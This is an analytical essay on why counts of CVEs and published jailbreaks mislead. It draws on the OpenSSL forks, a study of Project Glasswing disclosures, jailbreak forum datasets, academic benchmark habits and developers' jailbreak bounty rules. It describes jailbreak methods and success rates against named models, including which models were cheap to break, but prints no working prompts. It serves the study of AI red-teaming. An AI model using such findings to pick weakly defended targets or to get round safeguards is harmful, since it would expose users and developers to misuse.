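### Why a count of fixes is a poor measure of security

A more basic objection appears in *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by a researcher who has spent a career studying the National Vulnerability Database. Developers have usually fixed a flaw by the time it reaches the database, so the total is closer to a count of repairs. Suppose Microsoft fixes 30 flaws and Apple fixes 12. Microsoft's software may have had more flaws, or its engineers may have looked harder. Nobody knows how many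 flaws either company's software had originally, so the totals can't show which explanation is right.

The article describes a choice between two aeroplanes, based on meeting their mechanics. One mechanic has a polished pitch and a long checklist, and reports no problems. The other has ten years of notes on everything she fixed, how she found it and what her team did to prevent a repeat. Most people would rather fly on the second plane. But the comparison is slightly too favourable to high counts, because her notes describe causes and remedies, which a CVE total does not. The example shows that a high count is ambiguous, but gives no reason to think it is usually a good sign.

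Using counts as a score also changes how people behave. If customers punish a vendor for each flaw it admits, the vendor's easiest response is to stop looking for flaws or stop disclosing them. Academic researchers can distort the record too. They often justify a new tool for finding SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, by citing the thousands of cases others have found. The new tool then finds more of them, while other kinds of flaw get little attention.

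As an alternative, the article proposes measuring how often a project repeats its mistakes. One version is the share of reported flaws whose type had already been reported in that project. If 15 of 20 flaws were of familiar types (invented figures), the result would be 75%, which might suggest that the developers patch individual flaws without addressing the cause. A project with no reports gets no score, which is more sensible than a perfect one. However, attention still affects the measure, because if outsiders test a project for only one kind of flaw, nearly all its reports will be repeats.

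The best demonstration that a low count can mislead comes from cryptographic libraries, which programs use to encrypt data. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied eight of them. OpenSSL, the most widely used, had 153 CVEs from 2010 to 2020, while LibreSSL had six and BoringSSL had one. Both are forks that developers started from copies of OpenSSL's code in 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's private memory.

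The forks are younger than OpenSSL, which explains part of the gap. To examine the rest, Blessing and colleagues took 59 flaws that were in OpenSSL's code when the projects split but were found only later. They checked by hand whether each fork still had the faulty code. LibreSSL had 44 of the flaws and BoringSSL had 35, far more than their official totals of six and one.

The forks were somewhat safer than OpenSSL because their developers had deleted a lot of old code. BoringSSL's developers removed 70% of it, which eliminated about 41% of these flaws. BoringSSL's CVE total was 99% lower than OpenSSL's, which correctly indicated that BoringSSL had fewer flaws but greatly exaggerated the difference.

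For this reason Blessing and colleagues declined to compare projects by their raw totals, which they thought might reflect a vendor's reporting policy more than its security. The cryptographic libraries' flaws typically had a severity score of 5 out of 10, while the median for Google's Android system was 7.2. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that Android's developers tended to register only their more serious flaws.

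### Project Glasswing

These examples show that attention can distort a count, but not how much a count would change if search effort rose suddenly while the software stayed roughly the same. Anthropic created conditions close to these in April 2026, when its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The twelve named launch partners included Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and IBM joined in May. The partners used the model to search their own code and open-source software.

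In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these 13 organisations with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Chinese firms make a useful comparison because Anthropic's terms barred them from the model throughout. Most other large firms are less suitable because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and did not publish their names.

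Mosk's main calculation is a difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. For each firm and month, with N as the number of flaws disclosed, he fitted

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where "access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for the fact that Microsoft always discloses more than a small router maker, and the month effect allows for anything that affects all firms at once. The remaining term, β, captures the extra change at firms with access.

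Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level they would otherwise have reached. This is roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an average of 29 before the launch. The estimate is uncertain because the Glasswing group has only 13 firms, and a cautious 95% range runs from about 1.4 to 3.4 times. When he repeated the test with a false launch date a year earlier, he found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging.

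The raw averages show how the change would have looked to someone ranking vendors by CVEs.

| Firm | Had access? | Flaws per month, January 2024 to March 2026 | Flaws per month, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 100 | 592 |
| Google | Yes | 70 | 671 |
| Apple | Yes | 56 | 129 |
| Tenda | No | 42 | 30 |
| TOTOLINK | No | 23 | 41 |
| Huawei | No | 19 | 12 |

By this measure Google's software became almost ten times worse within months, while Huawei's improved by a third.

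It is much more plausible that Google and its partners were searching harder. Flaws present in unusually many product versions rose by about 80% relative to the Chinese firms, and it is hard to blame a sudden decline in programming for flaws that had survived many releases. The number of flaws credited to the firms' own security teams also rose, from about four per firm each month to 32. Old reports that vendors had held back don't explain the rise either, because the typical delay between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

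It is less clear whether the model was better at finding flaws or the firms searched more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The distinction hardly matters to a reader of CVE totals, because neither explanation implies that the software got worse.

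Epoch AI also describes a case where the extra search found little. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Finding only one flaw in a strong search of well-examined code is decent evidence that few flaws of the kind such tools can find are left, whereas the same count for a project that nobody has examined would be almost no evidence of this.

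### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk also tracked 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. None of them had access to the model. Those who usually searched Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with the firms' AI-assisted teams to find the same flaws.

After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Their chance of being active in a given month did not change, so they seem to have moved to other vendors' code without leaving the market. This would have raised those vendors' totals even if their software was no worse than before.

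Outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Better public AI tools or publicity around the launch may have attracted these newcomers, but both explanations are guesses. The 57% is a relative change among established specialists, and the change for each person was small. Researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years.

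The estimate is also imprecise. Mosk's standard error implies a 95% range from about 7% to 80% fewer. The specialists' advantage in Glasswing code was already shrinking during 2025, so part of the fall may have begun before the launch. The evidence that researchers respond to competition is worth taking seriously, but much weaker than the evidence that disclosures rose.

### A higher count alongside better defence

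More disclosures could have helped attackers, because each one reveals a flaw that some users haven't patched. Mosk found no sign of this in the first few months. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms.

But the number of exploited flaws did not fall. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws in total and attackers weren't exploiting the additional ones. Mosk calls the decline suggestive, and he could not have detected a moderate rise or fall in the number of attacks with his data.

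The argument that defence improved therefore rests mainly on the repairs. The firms disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as before, and vendors took no longer to fix the flaws that one large reporting programme sent them. Attackers could have found any of these flaws until someone fixed it. The software probably became safer for users who installed the updates, even though a simple count of flaws would have made it look much more dangerous. Mosk could not observe how many users installed them.

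The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, which are among the world's largest software producers, so smaller firms might not have seen the same rise. Chinese firms disclose under different rules, including a duty to report flaws to a government ministry within two days. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened those rules around the time of the launch and found none, but public data can't reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

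He therefore repeated the comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, stopping in May 2026 before Anthropic expanded the programme. Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 40% relative to this group, and the statistical evidence was weaker. This is probably partly because the comparison covers only the first two months. The effect relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller at first and grew over the summer. Anthropic had also given access at launch to more than 40 unnamed organisations, which may have included some of the 26.

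Finally, Mosk counted disclosures, which cover only some of the flaws people found. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from late May, that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. Totals may therefore keep rising for some time after the search has slowed. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Some of the flaws disclosed in July could easily have been found in April.

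### How far jailbreaks resemble software flaws

All four biases apply to jailbreaks, and some are probably worse. One enthusiast with a productive technique can fill a forum with variants, much as one researcher produced the symlink spike. Abstraction is a bigger problem for jailbreaks because CVE issuers at least have rules for splitting and merging reports, even if they follow them inconsistently. Measurement is also harder, because a crash can automatically confirm many memory flaws, but jailbreaks have no test as clear-cut.

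The lesson of the OpenSSL forks also seems to apply to AI models. Many developers build new models by further training someone else's open-weight model. A little-known derivative may have no published jailbreaks of its own but still be vulnerable to many that work on the original. Blessing and colleagues could check for inherited flaws by reading the code, but checking a language model would require running the attacks.

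When Microsoft finds a flaw in its own product, it often publishes a CVE, so a large internal search raises its total. AI developers, however, rarely publish individual jailbreaks that their own testers find. If a developer ran a Glasswing-style search for jailbreaks in its model and patched what it found before release, outsiders would have fewer left to discover, and the model's public count would probably fall.

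Repairs to AI models are also less final than repairs to ordinary software. The Communications of the ACM article compares fixing a flaw to catching a mouse, which proves that the house had mice but also that the trap works, and leaves one mouse fewer. A long list of fixed software flaws may therefore indicate careful maintenance. Patches for jailbreaks can be partial, so a similar list for a chatbot is weaker evidence of careful maintenance unless someone has checked that reworded versions of the jailbreaks fail too.

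Nobody could currently repeat Mosk's study for jailbreaks, because the necessary records don't exist. He had 176,384 CVEs with publication dates and affected vendors, and could identify at least one finder for 73% of them by combining the CVE list with vendors' acknowledgements and other sources. He also had catalogues of flaws that attackers had used. Jailbreaks have no common identifier, and no comparable catalogue lists the ones people have used to cause harm, so researchers can't check whether a model with many published jailbreaks is also the one that people misuse most.

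The movement of researchers between targets would matter most if it carried over to AI models. People who look for jailbreaks can switch models far more easily than a specialist in Apple's code can learn Oracle's. Better safeguards on one model could then raise the number of flaws reported in its competitors, although the prestige of breaking a hard target gives researchers a reason to stay with it. Mosk's results make such a shift plausible, but they come from a market in which most researchers want payment or professional credit.

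### When a count is still useful

Some researchers think criticism of flaw counts can go too far. Stefan Frei, who wrote one of the reports that relied on such data, told Dark Reading that overall trends should be valid if analysts keep using the same source. He compared the work to social science, where researchers can rarely repeat a measurement exactly but can still learn from imperfect data.

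Frei is right that using a consistent source removes some of the problem. It avoids most differences in how databases define and collect flaws, so a rise from one year to the next is less likely to come from a change in how flaws are counted. But it doesn't control for changes in how people search for flaws. The symlink spike, the growth of VulnDB's list and the Glasswing surge each appeared within a single source.

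Comparisons within one project are safer, because the developers' reporting habits and the people interested in the code tend to change slowly. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, studied eight years of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and found evidence that the rate of discovery was falling. He counted flaws that clearly came from the same discovery as one, so that they would not be mistaken for independent finds. The decline is reasonable evidence that the remaining flaws were becoming scarcer or harder to find, provided people had not lost interest in searching. Ozment acknowledged that this kind of analysis goes wrong when the number of searchers varies.

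Blessing and colleagues took the same approach to test whether adding code brings more flaws. They compared four versions of OpenSSL with each other instead of comparing OpenSSL with other libraries. On average, people later found about one flaw for every thousand lines of added code. Version 1.0.1, which introduced Heartbleed, was the outlier, with 1.76 per thousand lines. Blessing and colleagues suggest that the increased attention after Heartbleed's discovery may partly explain the extra flaws. Even within one project, then, a famous flaw can draw searchers to one version and raise its count.

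Mosk's study also depends on counts. They were informative because he knew which firms had gained a new way to search, when they gained it, and how a similar group without it had changed over the same period. He used the counts to measure a change in the search, not to rank the firms' security.

For jailbreaks, the closest thing to a fair comparison would be for a developer to run the same programme on two successive models, with similar participants, rules and hours. If participants submitted 40 valid reports on the first model and 10 on the second (invented figures), the second would probably be harder to break. The same numbers from public lists for two different companies would not justify that conclusion.

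## Which models and harms attackers and researchers have chosen

Existing counts suggest that attackers have spread their effort very unevenly across models, which makes the public record harder to interpret. On one large prompt-sharing site, about nine in ten jailbreaks from 2023 were for a single OpenAI model. Academic papers often report attacks on small open-weight models, some of them years old, and many papers use harmful requests from the same few lists.

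### Forums in ChatGPT's first year

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts. They searched three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets.

The researchers counted target models for only one of these sources, the website FlowGPT, where uploaders had to select a model for each prompt. About 90% of its jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5, the model used in the free version of ChatGPT, and 2.7% were for GPT-4. The rest included prompts for Google's PaLM 2 and several models based on Meta's Llama.

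GPT-4 accounted for only about ten of the 405 jailbreak prompts from FlowGPT. The most prolific Discord user in the study shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. One such user posting on FlowGPT could have multiplied GPT-4's count several times.

The other sources are less useful for comparing models because the researchers mostly found them by searching for ChatGPT. They ranked Reddit forums by how many posts contained the word "ChatGPT" and used the same word to search for Discord servers. Jailbreaks of rival models discussed elsewhere were unlikely to enter the dataset. The search terms therefore partly explain the total of 1,405 prompts, which limits its use as evidence of ChatGPT's weakness.

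Shen and colleagues also asked six models questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, at first without any jailbreak. GPT-3.5, the model that attracted most of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT, answered 41% of the questions, the lowest share of the six. Dolly, an open-weight model from Databricks, answered 86%. Nobody needs a jailbreak for a model that answers anyway, so some of the models with the weakest safeguards may have very few recorded vulnerabilities.

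The study has no data on failed attempts, so its counts measure attention and can't show which model was easier to break.

Attackers also changed where they posted. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts, but from September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than 75%. Someone who watched only Reddit could have concluded that people were losing interest in jailbreaks, when many had moved to another site.

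### Forums in 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored Reddit, Discord, the code-sharing site GitHub, X and several security forums from January to May 2025. After near-duplicates were removed, 198 prompts remained, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub, 8% from the security forums and none from X. The researchers did not count how often posters attacked each model, so the study can't show whether OpenAI's models were still the main targets.

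They tried many altered versions of the prompts on four OpenAI models and five of Anthropic's Claude models. The results depended on where the prompts came from.

| Source of the prompts | Success rate against Claude models | Success rate against OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Prompts collected only from Discord would have made the Claude models look more than twice as easy to break as the OpenAI models, while prompts collected only from GitHub would have made the OpenAI models look twice as easy to break. This is probably because the two communities prefer different methods. About half of the Discord prompts relied on psychological manipulation, while two-thirds of the GitHub prompts were technical.

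These differences are small in absolute terms, and the paper's success rates range from 2% overall in one analysis to between 11% and 17% in another, so the exact figures are shaky. The more general point, that choosing a forum also means choosing an attack method, is easier to believe.

### Discussion as a proxy for attention

A much larger study of general discussion of chatbots, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), analysed 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. OpenAI and its models received 63% of the mentions, compared with 12% for Google, 11% for Anthropic and 4% for xAI, which makes Grok.

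None of the 20 forums is devoted to jailbreaking, and many of the posts are about prices, coding or outages, so the shares are only a proxy for attackers' effort. If attackers divided their hours in the same proportions, OpenAI's models would get almost 16 times as many hours as xAI's. Early in a search, OpenAI's models would then have more jailbreaks on record, even if each hour spent on xAI's models produced ten times as many jailbreaks.

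Attention also changes quickly when a company releases a model. Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted posts that mentioned only one model in equal periods before and after each release. The number of these posts rose from 119 to 2,253 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek around the release of its R1 model, and from 331 to 1,839 for xAI around the release of Grok 3. But many of the DeepSeek posts were complaints about errors and downtime, and people couldn't jailbreak the model when it wasn't responding.

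There is some direct evidence that attackers react to releases too. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) observed that people published failures of each major company's new model within hours of its launch. If much of the search for failures happens in the first weeks after release, a month-old model might already have most of the entries it will ever get from enthusiasts. Dividing a model's entries by its age would then make new models look worse than old ones.

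Even a simple count of posts about each company depends on how researchers assign them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues assigned the forum r/LocalLLaMA to Meta because it is named after Meta's Llama models, and this gave Meta 10% of all posts. When they instead counted the models people named, Meta's share fell to 3%, probably because users of that forum discuss many companies' open-weight models. About 41% of mentions named only a company, and fewer than 8% gave a model's full name and version. A jailbreak post as vague as most of these mentions can't be matched to a particular model, so it can only affect the reputation of the whole brand.

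### How researchers settled on the same few models

Academic researchers choose targets for different reasons than forum users do. Chao and colleagues built their 2024 benchmark, JailbreakBench, around two commercial models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two open-weight models, Vicuna and Meta's Llama-2. University researchers had made Vicuna by further training a Llama model.

Researchers were already using these models. *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024), a paper from a few weeks earlier, had tested an attack on the same four families because they were "widely used". JailbreakBench made them more of a default. It included code for running all four models, and Chao and colleagues suggested that anyone submitting a new attack include prompts for Vicuna and Llama-2 so that others could compare it with earlier attacks. *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (2024), published later that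 year, used all four models and the benchmark's 100 harmful requests.

Researchers kept attacking Vicuna mainly because others had already attacked it. *Making Them Ask and Answer* describes the model as lacking safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so breaking it is weak evidence that an attack would work against serious safeguards.

Researchers can keep testing old models for years so that they can compare results. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) followed two earlier papers and ran its first tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and two early Claude models, including Claude 2 from 2023. It tested newer models, such as Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, only on a second set of requests.

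Companies eventually withdraw commercial models, which interrupts such comparisons. *AJF* (2025), a paper on another attack, used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because the researchers could no longer access the version of GPT-4 that earlier papers had used. They could still test Llama-2. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep attacking it indefinitely, so its record can keep growing long after most users have moved on.

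Some attacks also require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. One attack in JailbreakBench works by calculating how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's answer, which is impossible through a company's public interface. Chao and colleagues ran it directly on Vicuna and Llama-2, then reused the text it had found on Vicuna to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attack succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna and 4% of requests to GPT-4. GPT-4 may well have been more robust, but it was also tested only with text found on another model.

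### Target lists from autumn 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of target models across the whole jailbreak literature. The table compares the main tests in two papers from autumn 2026 with the 2024 benchmark. The two papers show that some old habits continue, but they are far too few to show how common those habits are.

*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attack that gets ten tries at each request. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested an attack that needs no repeated tries.

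| | Chao and colleagues, 2024 | Tan and colleagues, October 2026 | He and Li, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Baichuan2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Large open-weight models | None | None | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.5 |
| Commercial models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o |
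| Harmful requests | 100, of which 45 came from earlier sets | 200 from two earlier sets | 130 from two earlier sets |

The only model on both 2026 lists is Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither list includes a Grok model, although Timm and colleagues had found in July that Grok 4.5 took few resources to break. A tally of successful attacks from these two papers would therefore count Qwen2.5-7B twice and omit Grok.

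The commercial models that Tan and colleagues chose are all small, cheap members of their model families. Their attack succeeded on 19% of requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, but this is little evidence about Anthropic's larger models, which may have different safeguards. They also tested the commercial models on only one of their two sets of requests, so each attack produced ten results for open-weight models and three for commercial ones.

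He and Li attacked larger models, and later added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They believed they were the first to test jailbreaks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together. Two of those models date from 2025. If they are right, academic researchers took about a year to compare these well-known models under attack, and until then a lack of published jailbreaks would have been weak evidence that the models were safe.

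Tan and colleagues' attack needs only a text interface, so access to weights can't explain why the list they used includes five small models. Cost is probably part of the reason. One older attack that He and Li included for comparison used about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each request to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so running that one attack on one model took about 13 million tokens for their 130 requests. A laboratory can run a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B on its own hardware without paying for each token.

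### The same harmful requests

Researchers reuse requests even more than they reuse models. Both autumn 2026 papers and both of the 2025 papers described above drew on AdvBench, a 2023 collection of about 500 harmful requests. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench and another 27 from HarmBench, another collection, and a related competition. Chao and colleagues wrote the remaining 55, partly because many existing sets contained duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil.

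Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ten reused existing datasets. One did so because earlier papers had used the same dataset, which made comparisons fair. Two others had found few alternatives when they started. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, who probably have little money to build a new dataset or run large tests of commercial models.

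Someone who reuses a dataset usually adopts its definition of harm. One interviewee who used requests from AdvBench focused on illegal activity and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities, which seemed less severe. That is a reasonable priority, but if many researchers share it, there will be few published jailbreaks for disinformation, whether or not models resist such requests.

Repetition within a dataset can also distort a success rate. An interviewee who used BeaverTails, another popular dataset, found that most of its harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Suppose 20 of the 50 requests in a test are versions of the same question. Attacks on a model whose only weakness is on that topic could succeed 40% of the time, while attacks on a model with weaknesses on five other topics might succeed 10% of the time.

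OpenAI's rules have strongly influenced which harms researchers look for. Shen and colleagues took their 13 categories from the company's usage policy, and the ten categories in JailbreakBench also correspond to OpenAI's policies. Some of these categories cover things that other developers might allow. In Shen and colleagues' tests, jailbreak prompts got answers to 86% of questions about political lobbying and 79% of requests for legal opinions, averaged over the six models. An answer to a legal question isn't a jailbreak if the developer never meant its model to refuse such questions.

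Forum users often wanted something other than help making a weapon. Among the 11 largest groups of similar prompts in the 2023 study, the prompts in one group required the model to swear in every sentence. Such prompts provide little evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Researchers have also concentrated on single-message attacks. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only on these, although several thought that longer conversations revealed failures that single messages did not. A model that resists single-message attacks but fails in long conversations could therefore look more robust in the academic literature than it is.

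### Languages with few attackers

Most of this work is in English. Gasmi and colleagues collected prompts only from English-language public forums, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts. One of their interviewees had tested models in Spanish and Basque, which appears to be unusual.

The language of a request can change how a model behaves. Another interviewee asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. In English it gave a harsh, sarcastic warning, while in Chinese it told the user not to worry. This suggests that the results of English tests may not hold in other languages, though one anecdote about a harmless question doesn't show that safeguards are weaker in English or Chinese. If no one has published a Basque jailbreak for a model, probably very few Basque speakers have tried to attack it.

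Models that people use mainly in languages other than English may be missing altogether. Rahimzadeh and colleagues looked for forums about each major developer but found none on Reddit for the Chinese companies Baidu, Zhipu AI and Meituan, so they left those companies out. People presumably discuss those companies' models on Chinese sites, so a researcher who reads only English-language forums would miss any jailbreaks posted there.

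### Why people attack the models they do

In the two months after ChatGPT's release, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. Some worked at Microsoft or Google, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models might cause.

These motives fit a preference for famous new models, since curious people can explore a new model and find an audience by attacking a famous one. But the researchers asked why people attack language models at all, and their findings don't explain why someone would pick ChatGPT over a rival. There were also few rivals in late 2022. Payment and academic credit have become more important since then, and they may lead people to choose different targets.

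The sample is also biased, because the researchers first approached the people who were most active in public discussions of jailbreaks, then asked them to suggest others. They concluded that the activity was non-malicious, which is probably true of the people who wrote most of the early public record. But people with criminal aims have little reason to publish, and they would be even less likely to agree to a recorded video call.

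In the data of Shen and colleagues, 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts did so only once. Only 28 accounts shared prompts over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The interests of a few dozen enthusiasts could therefore have noticeably affected which models appeared in the record.

Forum posts can then influence what academics study. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed several researchers who had taken up the subject after seeing users get around a chatbot's safeguards. One became interested after seeing ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery posted on Reddit. If these researchers then study the model that first caught their attention, forum posts about it will lead to academic papers, and the two sources will seem to confirm each other.

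Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post certain jailbreak prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Until then, a count based on Reddit would have missed them, and a developer who relied on Reddit for warnings would not have known to patch against them.

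## How bounties, contracts and publication steer the search

Paid researchers, like Discord users, keep some jailbreaks off public sites. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find certain jailbreaks and require them to keep the results confidential. Most other leading developers pay nothing for jailbreaks. These policies affect which models skilled people attack and how much of their work becomes public, and both effects can distort the record.

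Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticized both policies in August 2026. They aren't neutral, since they want an independent body to handle jailbreak reports, but the developers' own rules mostly support their criticism.

### What five developers accept and pay for

Google announced the rules below in October 2025. The others are mostly from 2026.

| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Who may enter | Top pay for a jailbreak | Duration | Confidentiality |
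|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal | Approved applicants | $50,000 | Ongoing | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None | – | Nothing | Ongoing | – |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal | Invited or approved applicants | $35,000 | Ongoing | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5 only) | Cyber | Anyone | Nothing | Ongoing | Finder may publish once the timing is agreed |
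| Google | None | – | Nothing (other flaws: up to $20,000) | Ongoing | – |
| Meta | None | – | Nothing | Ongoing | – |
| SpaceXAI | None | – | Nothing (other flaws: up to $20,000) | Ongoing | – |

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI's example is one that only makes a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. The company pays for jailbreaks only in private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty on biological risks an ongoing programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

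The standard for winning OpenAI's biology bounties has changed. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required answers to five biology questions. Wins in the two programmes are therefore not equivalent, even though OpenAI calls both universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic's terms for reporting jailbreaks differ by type of harm. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives $35,000 as the top reward in the company's private biology programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote that programme's contract, which forbids participants to reveal even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, unless the company consents. By contrast, anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through Anthropic's unpaid channel without signing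 anything, and finders may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's public security bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address that anyone can use to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the paid programmes has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely. However, Anthropic's promises of a reply within three working days and of protection from legal action come from a policy written for flaws in its infrastructure and code, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that either promise applies.

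Google's AI bug bounty has excluded jailbreaks since at least 2023, when its rules put getting forbidden content in one's own session out of scope (Google, 2023). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company kept the exclusion in 2025 because it doesn't consider a reward programme the right format for problems with content. *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, by two Google security executives (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), explains that the feedback buttons inside Google's products record the model version and the user's context. Safety staff need those details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

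Feedback buttons are a sensible way to handle an occasional bad answer, but they work poorly for a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could flag a single response but not describe a method. They also got no acknowledgement that anyone had received the report. They dispute Google's view that fixes need long-term work, and Anthropic's successful fix after the Amazon report partly supports them.

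Since at least *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), Meta has asked for reports of privacy or security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Ordinary jailbreaks don't fit that description. SpaceXAI's rules, published when the company was still called xAI, direct jailbreak reports to a safety email address, while security flaws earn $250 to $20,000. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in 2025 and got only the automated response.

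### Who gets paid attention

Few developers have paid for universal jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed such a bounty only at Anthropic. OpenAI was offering one by September. The comparison listed no bounty of any kind for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

FAR.AI's random search found cheap universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 but none of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6, while SpaceXAI offers nothing for one of Grok. An expert who wants to be paid therefore has more reason to work on GPT-5.6 than on Grok, even though Grok was easier to jailbreak in FAR.AI's search.

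Paid testing can also end abruptly. OpenAI stopped accepting tests of GPT-5.5 after 27 July 2026, so the reward for breaking that model fell from $50,000 to zero, even though the model was no harder to break. Anthropic's programme in May 2025 was even shorter. Participants tested unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until the programme closed on 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). They then moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

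The bounties also cover few kinds of harm. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks in several high-risk areas, including chemical and biological weapons. The largest current rewards at both companies are for biology. None of the five developers has a standing reward for jailbreaks that help with fraud or disinformation. This is a defensible use of a limited budget, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than a scam, but it gives skilled hunters little financial reason to test how well models resist other misuse.

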